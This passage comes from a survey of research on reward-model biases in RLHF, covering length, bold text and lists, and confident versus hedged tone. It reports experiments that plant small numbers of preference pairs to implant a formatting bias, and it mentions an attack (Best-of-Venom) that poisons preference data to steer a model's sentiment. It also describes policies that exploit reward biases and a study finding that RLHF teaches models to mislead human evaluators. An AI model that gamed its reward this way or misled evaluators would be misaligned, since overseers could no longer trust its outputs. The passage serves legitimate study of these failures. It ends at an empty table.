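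They deliberately introduced an artifact by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen answers. A reward model trained in the usual way then favoured answers with this opening, and the augmented data weakened this preference. So the method can offset an artifact in the chosen answers by making the same phrase appear in rejected answers too.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) consider this kind of augmentation too coarse. They have a language model improve or degrade an answer in one respect, such as factual accuracy. Since a more accurate version may also be longer, they also train the reward model on the same two versions under an unrelated prompt, labeled as a tie. This teaches it not to favor the longer version when neither is relevant.

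### Do people simply prefer fuller answers?

A reward model should favour longer answers if they contain more of what people want. Singhal and colleagues concede that length can reflect informativeness, and one of their examples supports this. When asked which of four mixtures a magnet can separate, the SFT model picked paper and plastic cups. The RLHF model correctly picked iron and aluminium nails, then explained why the other mixtures would not work.

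Length-controlled comparisons try to separate the two. AlpacaEval 2 fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from length and other inputs, then estimates how often a model would win if length had no influence. In the table above, ODIN has a lower ordinary win rate than the original reward model (37.1% against 41.1%) but a higher length-controlled one (48.3% against 33.5%). The original reward model's advantage therefore came mostly from length. The new reward model from *RRM* does better than the original on both measures, even though its answers are shorter.

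These verdicts come from language models, which can have their own length biases. The human evidence in WebGPT supports the same conclusion but is less direct. People chose the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs, but the policy trained on those choices made its answers 130% longer, a much larger increase than such a mild preference justifies.

Controlling for length can also overcorrect. A thorough answer is longer because it covers more, so a regression that removes the effect of length may also remove credit for the coverage. The same problem arises when developers apply the correction during training.

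### A length penalty that cost accuracy

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested such a correction in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama 3.2, a model with three billion parameters, against a widely used reward model, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. They subtracted a penalty for every token, at a rate of zero, four or eight points per 100 tokens, and trained four policies at each rate.

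| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty made answers shorter than they were before training, and multiple-choice accuracy did not fall. But when the policy answered trivia questions in its own words, it was wrong much more often and stated slightly higher confidence in its answers. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. None of these changes occurred without the penalty, so RLHF alone did not cause them.

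Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. They argue that when a policy can no longer increase its reward by writing more, training shifts it toward other traits that the reward model scores highly. Hedges lengthen an answer and tend to lower its score, so confidence is an obvious substitute.

The results fit that account but don't establish it. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, and 15 of those 19 points came from falling accuracy, so the gap grew mainly because the policy did not become less confident as it got worse. The researchers did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change. They used one policy model, one reward model and one set of prompts, and the uncertainty range for the 41% figure is 29% to 52%. The experiment also changed the reward directly and left the preference pairs unchanged.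 It therefore shows what pressure towards short answers can do, whatever its source, but does not test the effect of rejected answers.

### Why a benchmark can miss the damage

Developers usually test a repaired reward model on a fixed set of prompts and answers. They check how often it ranks the better answer first, or whether its scores still correlate with length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed this way can certify a repair in general, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. The proof covers win rates on fixed pairs, but not benchmarks such as AlpacaEval, which judge new answers from the policy.

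The proof uses the fact that the tilt formula multiplies the reward into the starting policy, while the test set doesn't depend on the starting policy at all. A simplified version of their example has a reward model that adds up length, confidence and accuracy, each measured in standard deviations. True quality is accuracy alone. The repair removes length from the sum. If the three traits follow a normal distribution in the starting policy and β = 1, the repair changes average confidence by minus its correlation with length, and average accuracy by minus its correlation with length:

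| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful repair |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The rows differ only in the starting policy. They share the same reward model, repair and test set, so their test scores are also the same. The third row resembles the GRPO experiment if Llama's longer answers contain more hedging and are more often right.

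The theorem assumes that training reaches the exact optimum under the KL penalty. It also assumes that scores and traits stay within finite bounds on the starting policy's answers, and that no trait is a fixed combination of the others. The definition of an accidental trait further requires that each trait can vary while the rest stay fixed. The researchers admit that this condition is doubtful for language, since a very short answer has no room for many exclamation marks.

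The theorem also shows only what can happen, so benchmark scores still have some value. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. They show that measuring true quality and the other accidental traits in answers from the policies trained before and after the repair is enough to tell the four outcomes apart, though this covers only traits somebody thought to measure. They surveyed 30 published works on repairing such biases and found none that reported everything needed to distinguish the outcomes.

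### Reward models that prefer short answers

One published method for correcting length bias in reward models can overcorrect without this showing in the overall correlation between score and length. The method fits a curve of score against length across all answers to all prompts, then subtracts the curve. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the overall correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, four of the five models now favoured shorter answers, with correlations between −0.065 and −0.228. Three of those four had favoured longer ones before. The within-prompt correlations matter for best-of-n, which only compares answers to the same prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same correction left all five models favouring longer answers.

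A preference for short answers can also be present before anyone applies a repair. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five strong reward models and found that problems with length persisted despite years of work to fix them. Some of the models favoured short answers instead of long ones, and as a result they ranked long correct solutions to mathematics problems above short incorrect ones less often. The researchers attribute the reversal to developers curating their preference data to remove the old bias towards length. Of these findings, this one is the closest to a terse habit that began in the data, but it concerns reward models rather than the policies trained on them, and nobody retrained a reward model without the curation to confirm the cause.

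## 2024: Bold text and lists planted in the training data

Formatting suits an injection experiment better than length does, because researchers can remove bold type without changing any words, while it is hard to shorten an answer without changing what it says. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues planted small numbers of preference pairs that differed only in formatting, then traced the effect through the reward model to the policies trained with it. Earlier that year, *Best-of-Venom* had examined how an attacker could plant preference pairs to make a policy mention a particular entity with a particular sentiment. Zhang and colleagues applied the same kind of intervention to a habit that can also arise by accident.

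### Formatting in ordinary preference data

Before planting anything, Zhang and colleagues counted how many answers contained bold text or a list in four existing data sets:

| Data set | Who judged | Bold, chosen | Bold, rejected | Lists, chosen | Lists, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 7.6% | 4.5% | 38.8% | 31.7% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 3.2% | 2.6% | 34.5% | 27.9% |
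| RLHFlow (a mixture of open data) | Various | 2.4% | 1.7% | 15.0% | 10.8% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 42.8% | 16.8% | 61.7% | 50.0% |

Formatting was more common among the chosen answers in all four. This doesn't show that the judges preferred the formatting itself, since a stronger model may use more formatting and also give better answers. AlpacaEval compares every model with GPT-4, so its large gaps may partly reflect GPT-4's writing style.

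To test the judges directly, the researchers made 200 counterfactual pairs for each trait by collecting answers with that trait from seven open models and removing it to make a second version of each. A judge with no preference would pick each version half the time. Counting ties as half, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version in 89.5% of pairs and the list in about 76%. FsfairX, a reward model trained on the RLHFlow mixture, preferred bold text in 95.5% and lists in 68.5%. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove other biases, preferred lists even more often.

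GPT-4's preference for bold text could also outweigh content. In one example, two answers correctly calculated the length of a building's shadow. GPT-4 chose the one with more careful notation, but switched to the other when the researchers added bold type to it.

In the RLHFlow mixture, rejected answers were slightly more likely than chosen ones to contain emojis (0.61% vs. 0.49%) or exclamation marks (15.9% vs. 15.4%). The reward model FsfairX gave the version with emojis the higher score in only 15% of pairs, and the version with exclamation marks in 28.5%. This is consistent with the model having learned to penalise both traits from the rejected answers.

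Zephyr does not fit this pattern. It was trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, where exclamation marks were also more common among rejected answers, yet its implicit reward favoured them in 72% of pairs. The reward favoured bold text in only 37.5% of pairs, although bold text was more common among chosen answers.

### Planting the pairs

Zhang and colleagues started with UltraFeedback, which has several answers to each prompt and a GPT-4 score for each answer. They kept 71,600 pairs of answers whose scores differed by more than one point. To get a baseline without formatting, they deleted every example that contained bold text or a list.

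The researchers then removed the formatting from formatted answers and added each pair to the training data, with the original as the chosen answer and the plain copy as the rejected one. Both answers had the same content, so it cancelled in the Bradley-Terry formula and only the formatting could explain the label.

The weight formula from the worked example, w = ln(p / (1 − p)), shows why a few such pairs can have a large effect. No other pairs in the data differed in formatting, and the formatted answer won every time, so p = 1 and the formula gives an infinite weight. The actual weight stays finite because training stops after one pass through the data. Adding more planted pairs leaves p unchanged, but training then raises the weight more times. At a dose of 0.7%, each batch of 128 pairs contained about one planted pair.

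The researchers trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-it, the chat version of Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, and tested them on the counterfactual pairs:

| Planted pairs, as a share of the baseline data | Win rate of bold, after planting bold | Win rate of lists, after planting lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
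| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

A dose of 0.7% was at most about 500 pairs. For lists, most of the effect came from the first 100 or so pairs, while the preference for bold rose slowly and then jumped. The shapes of these curves are uncertain, because with 200 test pairs a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. But the total increases of 26 to 30 points are far too large to be sampling noise. When the researchers planted 0.7% bold and 1.4% list pairs together, the win rates were 83% for bold and 80% for lists. They used more list pairs because bold tended to dominate when the amounts were equal.

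A win rate measures how often a reward model scores a format higher, not by how much. If two answers are otherwise identical, a bonus of 0.01 points can decide the comparison as well as a bonus of five. We therefore can't tell from the 88% figure whether bold type could make a wrong answer outscore a correct one.

These results also don't show whether the rejected answers caused the preference for formatting. The only flaw in each planted rejected answer was the missing format, but every planted pair also added a formatted chosen answer to data that had none. To separate the two possible causes, the researchers could have paired the same chosen answers with worse answers that were also formatted. If the preference had then disappeared, that would have shown that the plain rejected answers were necessary to produce it.

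### A preference left after deletion

The baseline reward model preferred the bold version in 57.5% of pairs, even though its preference data contained no bold text. Zhang and colleagues conclude that deleting formatted examples does not completely remove the bias. This figure is weak evidence on its own, because a judge with no preference would deviate this far from 50% about 4% of the time. When the researchers deleted formatted pairs in a later experiment, the win rate for bold was 49%.

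If the remaining preference is real, it may have come from the starting model. Llama-3-8B-it had already gone through preference training, and it used bold text in more than 40% of its answers. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support for this idea. It compared the internal activity of six reward models built on Llama 3.1 when they processed formatted and plain versions of the same answers. The features that responded to formatting were mostly in the first few layers, and they carried over from one reward model to another. This suggests that reward models inherit their way of detecting formatting from a shared starting model, but it doesn't show that they inherit a preference for formatting.

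### From the reward model to the policy

The researchers first tried best-of-n sampling, drawing up to 256 answers to each prompt from Llama-3-8B-it. With the reward model trained on both kinds of planted pairs, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% for a single sample to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

These increases are modest. If the score had depended only on bold text, almost every prompt where the model sometimes used bold would have gotten an answer with bold text. The planted bonus must have been small compared with the other differences between answers, even though this reward model preferred bold in 83% of the counterfactual pairs.

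Zhang and colleagues then trained the same model with DPO. The model wrote five answers to each of 59,000 prompts. The answer that the reward model scored highest became the chosen one, and the answer it scored lowest became the rejected one. A bias learned from the first set of preference pairs could thus carry over into a second set, in which answers without bold text or lists would be rejected more often.

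All the resulting policies used more bold text and more lists than the starting model. Planting bold pairs increased bold more than using the baseline reward model did, and planting both kinds of pairs increased both formats further. Only the reward model differed between these runs, so they are the paper's best evidence that planted pairs can change a policy's habits.

The baseline reward model also increased formatting, both here and in best-of-n sampling. Zhang and colleagues see this as further evidence that deletion is not enough. But when the content was the same, the baseline had almost no preference for lists, which won 51% of the time. When a model writes freely, its lists may come with more detail or a clearer structure, and the reward model may have favoured those instead. The researchers could have checked this by stripping the formatting from the sampled answers before scoring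 them.

### Why fresh samples amplified the habit

Llama-3-8B-it already used so much formatting that the researchers switched to a plainer starting model for their next comparison. This was a version of Llama 3 from Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, which had been through SFT but not preference training. They used the reward model with both kinds of planted pairs and compared three methods:

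- In offline DPO, the starting model answered all 60,000 prompts before training began.
- In iterative DPO, the policy answered 20,000 prompts, trained on the resulting pairs, and then wrote new answers for the next 20,000.
- In PPO, the policy kept writing new answers throughout training, and the reward model scored them.

| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
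|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |

Offline DPO had few bold answers to learn from. If 0.37% of the starting model's answers contain bold text, only 1.8% of prompts, or about 1,100 of the 60,000, will have a bold answer among five samples. After one round of iterative DPO, the policy used about as much formatting as the offline policy. If 4.2% of its answers contain bold text, about 19% of prompts, or roughly 3,900 of the next 20,000, will have at least one bold answer. Each round thus produces more of the comparisons that train the model to use bold text.

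Iterative DPO also weakened the KL penalty, because after each round the researchers measured the penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. Under the tilt formula, each round multiplies the odds of a trait by exp(w / β), so three rounds have the same effect as one round with β divided by three. Adding more pairs to a single round does not shift the optimum, which would explain why 60,000 offline pairs had no more effect than the first 20,000 iterative ones.

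But the formula overstates the effect. Offline DPO multiplied the odds of bold by about 12. Three steps of that size would have brought bold's share to 86%, far above the actual 26.9%.

The comparison between PPO and offline DPO is less controlled because PPO's β started at 0.01, a tenth of the value used for DPO. The weaker penalty may explain some of the difference.

Dong and colleagues recommend iterative training because a fixed data set covers only a small part of what a policy might write, and the policy's answers can move far from that data during training. If people judged the new answers, they could notice a growing habit and start to reject it. But human feedback is expensive, so Dong and colleagues used a reward model as the judge, as did Zhang and colleagues. The policy then had more opportunities to exploit the same bias with its new answers.

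The length-controlled win rate on the benchmark rose in every round of iterative DPO, but GPT-4, which judged the answers, also preferred bold text and lists. Scores on mathematics and programming tests changed much less. Accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems rose from 76.9% to 80.5%, while the score on a programming test fell from 63.4% to 62.8%.

The table has no policy trained from this starting model with the baseline reward model, so it doesn't show how much of the formatting came from the planted pairs. Zhang and colleagues also measured a policy that Dong and colleagues trained from the same starting model, with iterative DPO and a reward model trained on a larger set of ordinary data. It used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, more than any policy in the table. A PPO policy from another project, OpenRLHF, used it in only 7.9%. Ordinary preference data may therefore be enough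 to produce the habit, but these policies differed in too many ways to tell which part of the data caused it.

The planted pairs were also unusually clear. Natural pairs differ in content as well as format, and some favour the plain answer, so a reward model would probably learn less about bold text from 500 natural pairs. All the training runs used models with eight billion parameters, and the researchers say they lacked the resources to repeat the DPO and PPO experiments with larger ones.

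### Repairing the reward model

Zhang and colleagues next looked for ways to remove the bias, this time leaving the naturally formatted answers in UltraFeedback. Without a fix, the reward model preferred bold in 89% of pairs and lists in 92.5%. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) repeated the set-up in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* and took the training data to include the planted pairs as well.

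The simplest repair was to delete every pair with a formatted answer. This brought both win rates close to 50%, but it removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. The researchers blame the smaller data set for the loss of accuracy. They could have tested this by deleting the same number of pairs at random.

Their alternative was a reward model with two output scores, or heads, adapted from the method that Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, developed for length. One head is supposed to measure quality and the other formatting. Their sum has to predict which answer won, and an extra term in the loss pushes the two apart:

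extra loss = λ × (|correlation of quality score with format count| − correlation of format score with format count)

The format count is the number of bold words or list items in an answer, and λ sets how strong the correction is. The loss is lowest when the quality score is unrelated to formatting and the format score closely tracks it. In *ODIN*, developers then discard the second head and train the policy on the quality score alone. Zhang and colleagues write that they evaluated the format score, but this appears to be a mistake, since the head that produces that score learns to track formatting.

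Bold text is rare, which makes the method harder to apply than it is for length. Many batches contain almost no bold text, so the correlations jump around. The researchers therefore grouped pairs by whether they contained the format and skipped the extra loss for batches without any. They measured accuracy on RewardBench after removing test pairs in which only one answer was formatted:

| Repair | Bold win rate | List win rate | Reasoning | Safety | Hard chat | Chat |
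|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 89.0% | 92.5% | 85.1% | 83.1% | 71.4% | 98.3% |
| Deleting formatted pairs | 49.0% | 52.5% | 81.4% | 75.5% | 64.4% | 92.2% |
| Two heads, bold only, ungrouped (λ = 0.1) | 56.0% | not reported | 81.0% | 75.8% | 63.3% | 84.2% |
| Two heads, bold only, grouped (λ = 0.1) | 54.5% | not reported | 88.6% | 83.3% | 72.5% | 98.0% |
| Two heads, bold and lists, grouped (λ = 0.2) | 50.5% | 53.0% | 89.7% | 82.9% | 72.8% | 97.2% |

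With grouping, the two-head model lost almost all of its preference for formatting, with little or no loss of accuracy. Li and colleagues got similar win rates, 51.2% for bold and 52% for lists, with another method. They trained a small classifier to tell from the reward model's internal activity which answer had the trait, and trained the reward model so that the classifier would fail. They report higher accuracy on three of the four RewardBench categories. However, they started from the newer Llama 3.1 and apparently copied the results for the other methods from Zhang and colleagues, so some of the gain may come from the starting model.

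Neither team trained a policy with its format-corrected reward model. Zhang and colleagues used theirs only to rank existing chatbots, which moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet up two places and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 down three. The experiments with length penalties showed that training a policy on a corrected reward can change some other trait.

In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) did train policies after repairing reward models. They edited only the final layer of each of five reward models to weaken biases towards features such as length, formatting and confidence. One test used pairs in which the answer people preferred was shorter than the other and had no more formatting. The original reward models scored the preferred answer higher in only 33% of these pairs on average, and the edited ones in 51%.

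They then trained two small policies with GRPO, using one of the reward models before and after editing. Answers from Qwen3-4B averaged 274 words before training, 331 after training with the original reward model and 285 after training with the edited one. Another language model judged answers from the policies trained with the edited reward model to be less wordy and less sycophantic, with no meaningful loss of quality. These tests did not measure how often the policies used bold text or lists.

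## 2024 to 2026: Confident tone and hedging

Preference data can teach a policy to sound sure or to add caveats, depending on which answers raters reject. Raters who cannot check an answer may reject the one that sounds unsure, and the policy learns to drop its caveats. If raters do check, they may reject confident mistakes, which teaches the policy to hedge or to decline to answer. OpenAI's developers suspected that InstructGPT hedged because they had asked labellers to reward humility, but most later studies of reward models found a bias towards confidence.

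Even perfect labels can train a bad habit if the reward model can't tell correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose raters always prefer the direct version of a correct answer and the hedged version of a wrong one. If 70% of the pairs that differ in hedging contain correct answers, raters prefer the hedged version in the other 30%. The reward model can learn only one weight for hedging, ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85, so it penalises caveats even in wrong answers. If only 30% of the pairs contain correct answers, the weight is about +0.85, and the same raters' preferences train the policy to hedge everything.

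### Hedges among the rejected answers

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for this bias in four data sets behind an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They counted expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain", and of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, maybe":

| | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |
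| Expressions of uncertainty | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Confident phrases and hedges were both more common in the rejected answers. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than answers marked as certain. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty.

If 9% means that hedged answers won 45.5% of the comparisons and plain ones 54.5%, the weight on hedging is about −0.18. Under the tilt formula with β = 0.1, the share of hedged answers would then fall from 50% to 14%.

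The reward model trained on these data seems to have penalised hedges much more heavily. The researchers used it to score replies to questions about capital cities, each consisting only of an opening such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, certain ones 0.82 and uncertain ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and uncertain openings means a 99.7% predicted chance that the plain one is preferred. But reward models rarely score such fragments, so the gap may be smaller for complete answers.

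The counts don't show that raters disliked the hedges themselves. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine chatbots to express their confidence on multiple-choice questions, answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and answers that expressed uncertainty 32%. If the preference data follow the same pattern, hedged answers may have lost because they were more often wrong.

The researchers also compared models at different stages of training. The base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, and so did a version of GPT-3 after SFT. The versions trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often. This suggests that preference training caused the change, although nobody outside the companies could check what else had changed between versions.

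A model can mislead people by leaving out a caveat, which can have much the same effect on them as adding "I'm sure". In a trivia game, participants relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers marked as certain, but looked up roughly 90% of the hedged ones.

### Reward models that favour stated confidence

Pairs of answers that differ only in stated confidence can separate the effect of confidence from that of quality. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answers from RewardBench and made two copies of each, one ending with a confidence score between 7 and 10 and the other with a score between 0 and 3. A reward model for PPO and the implicit reward of a model trained with DPO both consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even for answers that RewardBench labels as rejected.

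Preference data sets generally contain no such confidence scores, so the reward models are very unlikely to have learned this bias from pairs of answers with different scores. They may have generalised from hedges in ordinary prose, or inherited a tendency to favour high numbers from the language model they started from. Leng and colleagues did not test either explanation.

They did test what the bias does to policies. A policy is well calibrated if the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error measures departures from this by sorting answers into bands of stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. The researchers trained Llama 3, with eight billion parameters, in three ways. One run used PPO on ordinary prompts. The other two asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts and differed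 only in the reward model. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points when the policies answered directly, without reasoning first:

| Test | After SFT | PPO, ordinary prompts | PPO, confidence prompts, original reward model | PPO, confidence prompts, corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 86.1 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 83.9 |
| SciQ (science) | 9.3 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 2.7 |
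| CommonsenseQA | 20.8 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 12.1 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 46.1 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 39.9 |
| Object counting | 50.5 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 47.9 |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 40.8 | 49.5 | 38.5 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but here the calibration error fell on four of the six tests. Perhaps the reward model's bias had little effect because those prompts did not ask for a confidence score. When the prompts did ask for one and the original reward model was used, the error was higher than after SFT on five tests.

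This apparently happened because the policy learned to claim full confidence almost every time. If a policy is overconfident in every confidence band, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. That sum averages about 94% after SFT and 99.7% after PPO with the confidence prompts and the original reward model.

To correct the reward model, the researchers trained it further on copies of chosen and rejected answers with random confidence scores attached. It learned to prefer the high-confidence copy of a chosen answer and the low-confidence copy of a rejected one. Policies trained with the corrected reward model had lower calibration error on all six tests than policies trained on the same prompts with the original. The same happened with another model, Mistral 7B. This is good evidence that preference pairs can control how much confidence a policy's answers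 express.

The reward model probably learned mostly from the rejected answers. The original model already favoured high confidence on chosen answers, so the new information came from pairs that ranked a rejected answer with high confidence below the same answer with low confidence. But Leng and colleagues always trained on these together with the pairs made from chosen answers, so they did not test whether the rejected answers were enough on their own.

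A DPO version tested on Mistral halved the calibration error on TruthfulQA, from 21.2 to 10.4 points, compared with extra DPO training on the same answers without the confidence comparisons. On SciQ, however, it raised the error from 1.5 to 9.7 points.

### Five newer tests of reward models

The bias against hedging has persisted in newer reward models. Fein and colleagues tested the OpenAssistant model and four much stronger ones on questions about mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. They introduced the same answer with either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five favoured the direct version of a wrong answer over the hedged one. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. A length penalty also rewards dropping caveats, because they make answers longer. Lamparth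 and colleagues had earlier found that a policy trained with such a penalty stated slightly more confidence as its accuracy fell.

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias without retraining. A reward model represents an answer internally as a long list of numbers, or vector, h. The researchers averaged these vectors over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference as the direction p, scaled to length one. They then subtracted the part of each vector that lies along p:

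new h = h − α (p · h) p

At α = 1 this removes the direction completely. Most reward models compute the score from h with a fixed set of weights v, so the score changes from v · h to

v · h − α (p · h)(v · p)

The correction therefore works like changing the weight of one trait in the earlier worked example. Two answers that differ only along p get the same score at α = 1.

After the correction, all five reward models penalised hedges less. They tended to score the direct version higher when they had ranked the correct answer first without hedges, and the hedged version higher when they had ranked a wrong answer first. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the standard test, stayed at 70.1%.

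A second experiment attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers. The researchers checked whether the level that a reward model favoured matched its own ability to pick out the correct answer. A correlation of one would be a perfect match:

| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skywork, Qwen, 0.6 billion | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
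| Allen Institute, Llama, 8 billion | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork, Llama, 8 billion | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| OpenAssistant | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for the larger Qwen model but cut it by more than half for both Llama models. The Llama models were better calibrated to begin with, so their confidence directions probably carried useful information as well as bias. At α = 1.5, the correlation was close to zero for all five models.

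All five reward models were also influenced by an answer's position in a list, and removing a direction reduced this effect in three of them. The models agreed with a user's wrong suggestion on 24% to 63% of the questions they could otherwise answer. Removing a direction for agreement had unwanted side effects, such as reducing agreement with users who were right. The models' scores correlated weakly with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models.

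Fein and colleagues did not train policies with the corrected reward models or examine the preference data. Their tests show that the bias against hedging is widespread, but do not show that rejected answers caused it.

### Training against confident mistakes

The clearest preference-data experiment in the opposite direction comes from Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*. They had Mistral 7B answer each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times. A second model, acting as a listener, read each answer with the key words hidden and decided from its wording whether to believe it. The researchers then ranked the answers:

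1. Correct answers that the listener believed, and wrong answers that it doubted.
2. Correct answers that it doubted.
3. Wrong answers that it believed.

A convincing mistake was therefore always the rejected answer when paired with anything else. The researchers trained six models with DPO on about 14,000 such pairs. For comparison, they trained the same models on pairs that only set correct answers against wrong ones. The table shows how often the models gave no usable answer, which usually meant that they admitted not knowing:

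| Model | Before training | Trained on correctness only | Trained on correctness and the listener's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.8% | 8.9% | 25.3% |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 13.8% | 5.5% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 13.2% | 9.6% | 35.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 2.9% | 9.4% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 12.9% | 12.2% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, chat | 2.3% | 5.3% | 4.6% |

None of the training pairs contained an admission of ignorance, so the models must have generalised from milder signs of doubt. When asked which Michelle Pfeiffer film got a boost from a Coolio song, the trained Mistral model guessed a Batman film and added that it was not too sure. It also became more assertive when it was right. After correctly answering that the attack on Pearl Harbor happened in December, it gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its reason and claimed 100% confidence.

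Five human annotators also judged answers from the base Mistral model before and after training. On questions whose answers they didn't already know, the annotators accepted 32 wrong answers before training and 17 after. The number of correct answers they accepted barely changed, from 31 to 30.

Penalising mistakes alone made three of the six models decline to answer more often and the other three less often. This makes sense if wrong answers were not consistently more confident than correct ones, because the models would then have learned little about tone from the pairs. *LACIE* tied tone to accuracy directly in its pairs, but it changed both the chosen and the rejected answers, so its experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

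Other evidence for this direction comes from reinforcement learning with hand-designed rewards. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B a reward of one if it said "I don't know" or if its answer did not contradict documents from the web, and zero if any part of the answer did. Before training, the model rarely declined to answer, even when the prompt allowed it. After training, it declined 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and 27.5% in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. When the researchers told it to guess, it was about as accurate as before training, so it had not forgotten the answers.

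This reward makes declining every question the safest strategy, since an answer can never earn more than a refusal. The KL penalty prevents that, because the penalty is smaller if the model keeps answers that are usually right and replaces only those that are usually wrong.

Chen and colleagues also tried DPO, pairing the most and least accurate of eight answers to each prompt. The share of wrong answers on PopQA fell only from 71.2% to 65.2%, compared with 26.8% under the hand-designed reward. DPO did not improve a smaller model's results on PopQA. Rejecting inaccurate answers is evidently not enough to make a model admit ignorance, at least when the training pairs contain few examples of it.

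Small changes to the scoring can change whether a model guesses or refuses. *TruthRL* (2025) found that scoring a refusal the same as a wrong answer drove refusals almost to zero. If both lose a point, a guess can't score worse than a refusal and may score better. When refusals scored zero, the model kept declining some questions. If a correct answer gains a point and a wrong answer loses one, guessing then raises the average score only when it is right more than half the time.

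Training against overconfidence can also make a model refuse or hedge too much. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewarded a model for declining unanswerable questions. Without a penalty for declining answerable ones, the model refused many of those too, and its accuracy dropped sharply. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to describe images by scoring individual claims. To keep the model from gaming the judge by hedging systematically, it sets an allowance for hedges that grows with caption length and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each hedge above it.

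These experiments show that penalising false claims can make a policy decline to answer. But the penalty was set directly rather than learned from preference pairs, so the evidence that rejected answers cause the same habit is weak.

### Convincing answers and a disputed experiment

A language model can sound convincing by giving more detailed arguments as well as by dropping hedges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) claimed that ordinary RLHF teaches models to do this without anyone intending it. In one task, Llama 2 read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. One reward model was trained on general chatbot preferences and another on people's judgements of such arguments. In a second task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward when they passed the two simplest tests.

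The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the answers about passages within three minutes each, and ten students to judge the programs within ten minutes. RLHF barely improved accuracy, but approval rose:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
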